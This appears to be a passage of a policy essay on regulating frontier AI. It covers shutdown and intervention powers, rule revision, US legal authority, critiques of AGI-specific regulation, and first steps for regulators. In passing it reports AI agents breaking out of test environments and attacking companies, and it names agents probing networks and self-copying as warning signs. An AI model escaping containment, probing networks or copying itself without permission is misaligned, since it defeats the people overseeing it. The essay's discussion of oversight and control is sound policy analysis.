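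The companies disagree more about the power to block releases than about testing. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants to regulate models like aircraft, with officials able to block or reverse a release if a model fails its tests. OpenAI's June blueprint left every release decision to the developer. In its later *AI policy window*, OpenAI calls for shared "safety bars" that would determine when development should slow or stop, and accepts that meeting them matters more than keeping up the pace of development. Regulators could ask OpenAI whether they would be able to enforce those bars against it.

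The World Internet Conference recommends setting danger thresholds before deployment and keeping several ways to intervene. People could take over a task, remove some of the system's functions, restore an earlier version or shut everything down. If a company's agent that handles customer orders starts probing the company's network, staff could first cut its network access and process orders by hand, which costs much less than shutting down the whole business. A regulator with such options can act sooner, because acting on a false alarm does less damage.

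An off switch creates its own risks. Participants in the Millennium Project's study pointed out that attackers could use it, that someone could trigger it by mistake, and that suddenly stopping an AGI might cause harm if people depended on it. Developers should therefore rehearse a shutdown while the regulator watches. The regulator also needs someone on duty at all hours, which takes about five people per post. They need direct contacts at each developer and the authority to give an order at night.

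The British institute's quick isolation of its own misbehaving agents is the best practical evidence for having the controls ready beforehand.

### Revising the rules

Rules for AI can quickly become outdated, missing new dangers or burdening companies for no benefit. The EU has tried to avoid this with technology-neutral rules, which regulate what a product does without naming the technique behind it. The experts surveyed by Ojanen and colleagues put more trust in authorities that have the resources and commitment to enforce the law over time than in technology-neutral wording. The sample was small, with only three industry responses across the two rounds. But the dispute over OpenAI's own safety framework in California supports the experts' view, since a well-drafted duty achieves little if officials cannot show that a company broke it.

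In 2025 the EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff, but many of them promoted AI rather than enforcing the AI Act. An agency that enforces rules also needs a few researchers to find out which rules work. They could compare what auditors reported with what later went wrong. They would propose a wider definition of a reportable incident if the existing one had missed something, and would propose dropping a particular audit if for years it had revealed only what developers had already disclosed. The best precedent is the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA, which officials loosened as evidence accumulated.

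Outsiders can help only if they know what the rules are, and the White House has not published its framework. The coalition organised by ARI warned that sharing a framework only with the largest AI companies could let the industry shape the rules to suit itself (regulatory capture) and put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage.

### What needs a new law

American agencies could do part of this work now. They also buy a lot of software, so as customers they can influence developers. OpenAI suggests that they refuse to use frontier models that have not been through a recognised safety evaluation.

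| Task | What US agencies can do now | What needs an act of Congress |
|---|---|---|
| See | Accept voluntary reports; the FTC can order companies to answer detailed questions | A permanent duty to report incidents and near misses |
| Test | Test the models that companies submit; refuse to buy untested ones | Access before release and during internal use, even if the company objects |
| Require | Publish standards; write safeguards into government contracts | Safeguards and audits at every frontier developer |
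| Stop | Restrict exports | A clear power to halt a model inside the country, with a right of appeal |
| Revise | Update standards, orders and contracts | Power to change binding rules without a new statute each time |

Presidents can sometimes regulate AI by applying an old law beyond its original purpose. In October 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant to secure supplies for national defence, to require companies to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Critics doubted that the act allowed this, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A regulator that relies on such a power may get information quickly but cannot count on keeping the power after the next election.

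The European Commission, by contrast, already has most of the powers in the right-hand column, so its main problem is finding enough skilled people to use them. Britain has skilled testers but would need to pass a law for almost every compulsory measure.

### The case against special rules for AGI

In 2023 the economist James Broughel argued in *Rules for Robots* against rushing into AI regulation. He works at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American think tank that favours limited government. He accepted that existential risk may need more aggressive solutions than ordinary risks if the danger proves large enough. But he thought advocates of new agencies and licences had shown neither how serious the problem was nor that their remedies would work.

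This was a fair description of many proposals in 2023, and part of it still holds. The expert surveys measure opinion, and nobody has shown that an audit prevents a loss of control. But the rest is less accurate now that AI agents have broken out of test environments and attacked real companies, and the bills before Congress are specific enough for critics to examine clause by clause. Incident reports and outside tests produce evidence, so the current lack of it is also a reason to support them.

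Broughel also argues that one set of rules cannot suit self-driving cars, military drones and misleading videos, and that many of these uses already have regulators. That is a good reason not to create an agency for everything that uses AI, but a less convincing reason not to create one for frontier models, which can be dangerous before anyone has chosen a use for them. A road safety agency cannot inspect the environment in which OpenAI tests its agents for hacking ability, and no other agency is responsible for doing so.

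His faith in self-regulation also has some support. Companies lose customers when their products misbehave, and they can respond faster than a ministry. OpenAI shelved a model it could not keep within its limits. But markets work best when harm is frequent, visible and small enough for the company to survive, because customers can then compare products and switch. After a permanent loss of control, customers could not switch to a more careful developer.

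The hardest question he raises is how to weigh the risk of extinction against the deaths that delaying AI could cause. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, for illustration, that advanced AI would prevent 1 percent of those deaths. A one-year delay would lead to 600,000 more deaths, while extinction would kill about 8 billion people. On these assumptions, the delay would be worth it if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 1 in 13,000.

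Broughel warns against "Pascal's mugging", named after a thought experiment in which a stranger demands your wallet and claims that he will otherwise cause unimaginable harm. If the threatened harm is large enough, even a tiny chance that he is telling the truth seems to justify handing it over. By the same logic, anyone could justify any rule by inventing a large enough catastrophe.

Regulators should ask for evidence that a danger is real and that a proposed rule would reduce it. There is some evidence that loss of control over AI is a real danger. The median AI researcher surveyed in 2023 put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 5 percent, which is not tiny, though it is only an opinion. The evidence that a rule would reduce the danger is weaker, because a delay could raise the risk if it only let a less careful company take the lead.

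Other sceptics would rely on general liability law. A court examines an actual injury, hears both sides and makes the responsible company pay, so legislators do not have to predict how AI will fail. This approach has advantages for limited harms, but victims can sue only if they know whose agent injured them. Reporting duties would help them find out. Liability is also weak against the largest risks, so it works well alongside other rules but cannot replace them.

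Waiting for better evidence is sensible when mistakes are reversible and the evidence will emerge without government action, but it isn't clear that either is true of artificial general intelligence. AI companies hold much of the relevant information, so a government could wait ten years and still know little. Those who favour waiting should also say what evidence would change their minds. If it would be a model copying itself to outside servers without permission, legislators could write a rule now that takes effect only when that happens.

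Some critics distrust the AI companies that ask for regulation. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said he was "deeply suspicious" of those that lobbied for regulation while seeking exemptions from competition law, and warned of "moat digging", or keeping out smaller rivals. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, responded to a similar appeal by saying the companies "could just stop", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Ferguson's concern is a good reason to publish the rules, exempt small developers whose models are not dangerous, and let an agency approve any agreement between competitors. Sinofsky is right that companies can do more on their own, but one company's pause does not bind the others.

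Jensen Huang of Nvidia has a different objection, which is that open models, which anyone can download, give American developers and defenders against hackers more tools (Axios, *AI's manifesto war*, 2026). The attack on Hugging Face supports his argument, because the company had to use a Chinese open model to investigate it. Rules should therefore give defenders reliable access to good models. But open models especially need testing before release, because nobody can recall them.

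### What to do first

A regulator who thinks AGI may be two or three years away cannot wait for perfect standards, because many detailed rules would take effect too late to matter. It should first place experienced evaluators in the few leading companies within months, by agreement if no law requires it, and have them concentrate on the companies' internal use of AI and on AI that does AI research. It should also settle who can order a halt, and rehearse one with each developer. Mistakes would be likely, so each emergency measure should expire after a year or so unless officials renew it.

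If AGI is probably decades away, the drawbacks of the same emergency measures would outweigh their benefits. The regulator would do better to train evaluators, fund research into reliable tests and build up a record of incidents. Strict limits on training compute would be a poor choice, because better methods would make them obsolete long before they were needed. The regulator could also leave most present harms to the authorities that already oversee roads, medicines and banks.

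Most regulators cannot tell which of these situations they are in, and forecasters cannot settle the question. They should begin with incident reports, skilled staff and access for outside testers, which are useful in either case. They could then ask the legislature for stricter rules that take effect only when an agreed warning sign appears. For example, a company might have to give evaluators continuing access within 30 days of its AI running more than half of the company's research experiments without meaningful human review.

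Preparing too early would not cost much. A team of 100 specialists at $500,000 each, including equipment, would cost $50 million a year. If AGI turned out to be 20 years away, the government would have spent $1 billion, and the team could have used those years to test ordinary models for their ability to help hackers and terrorists.
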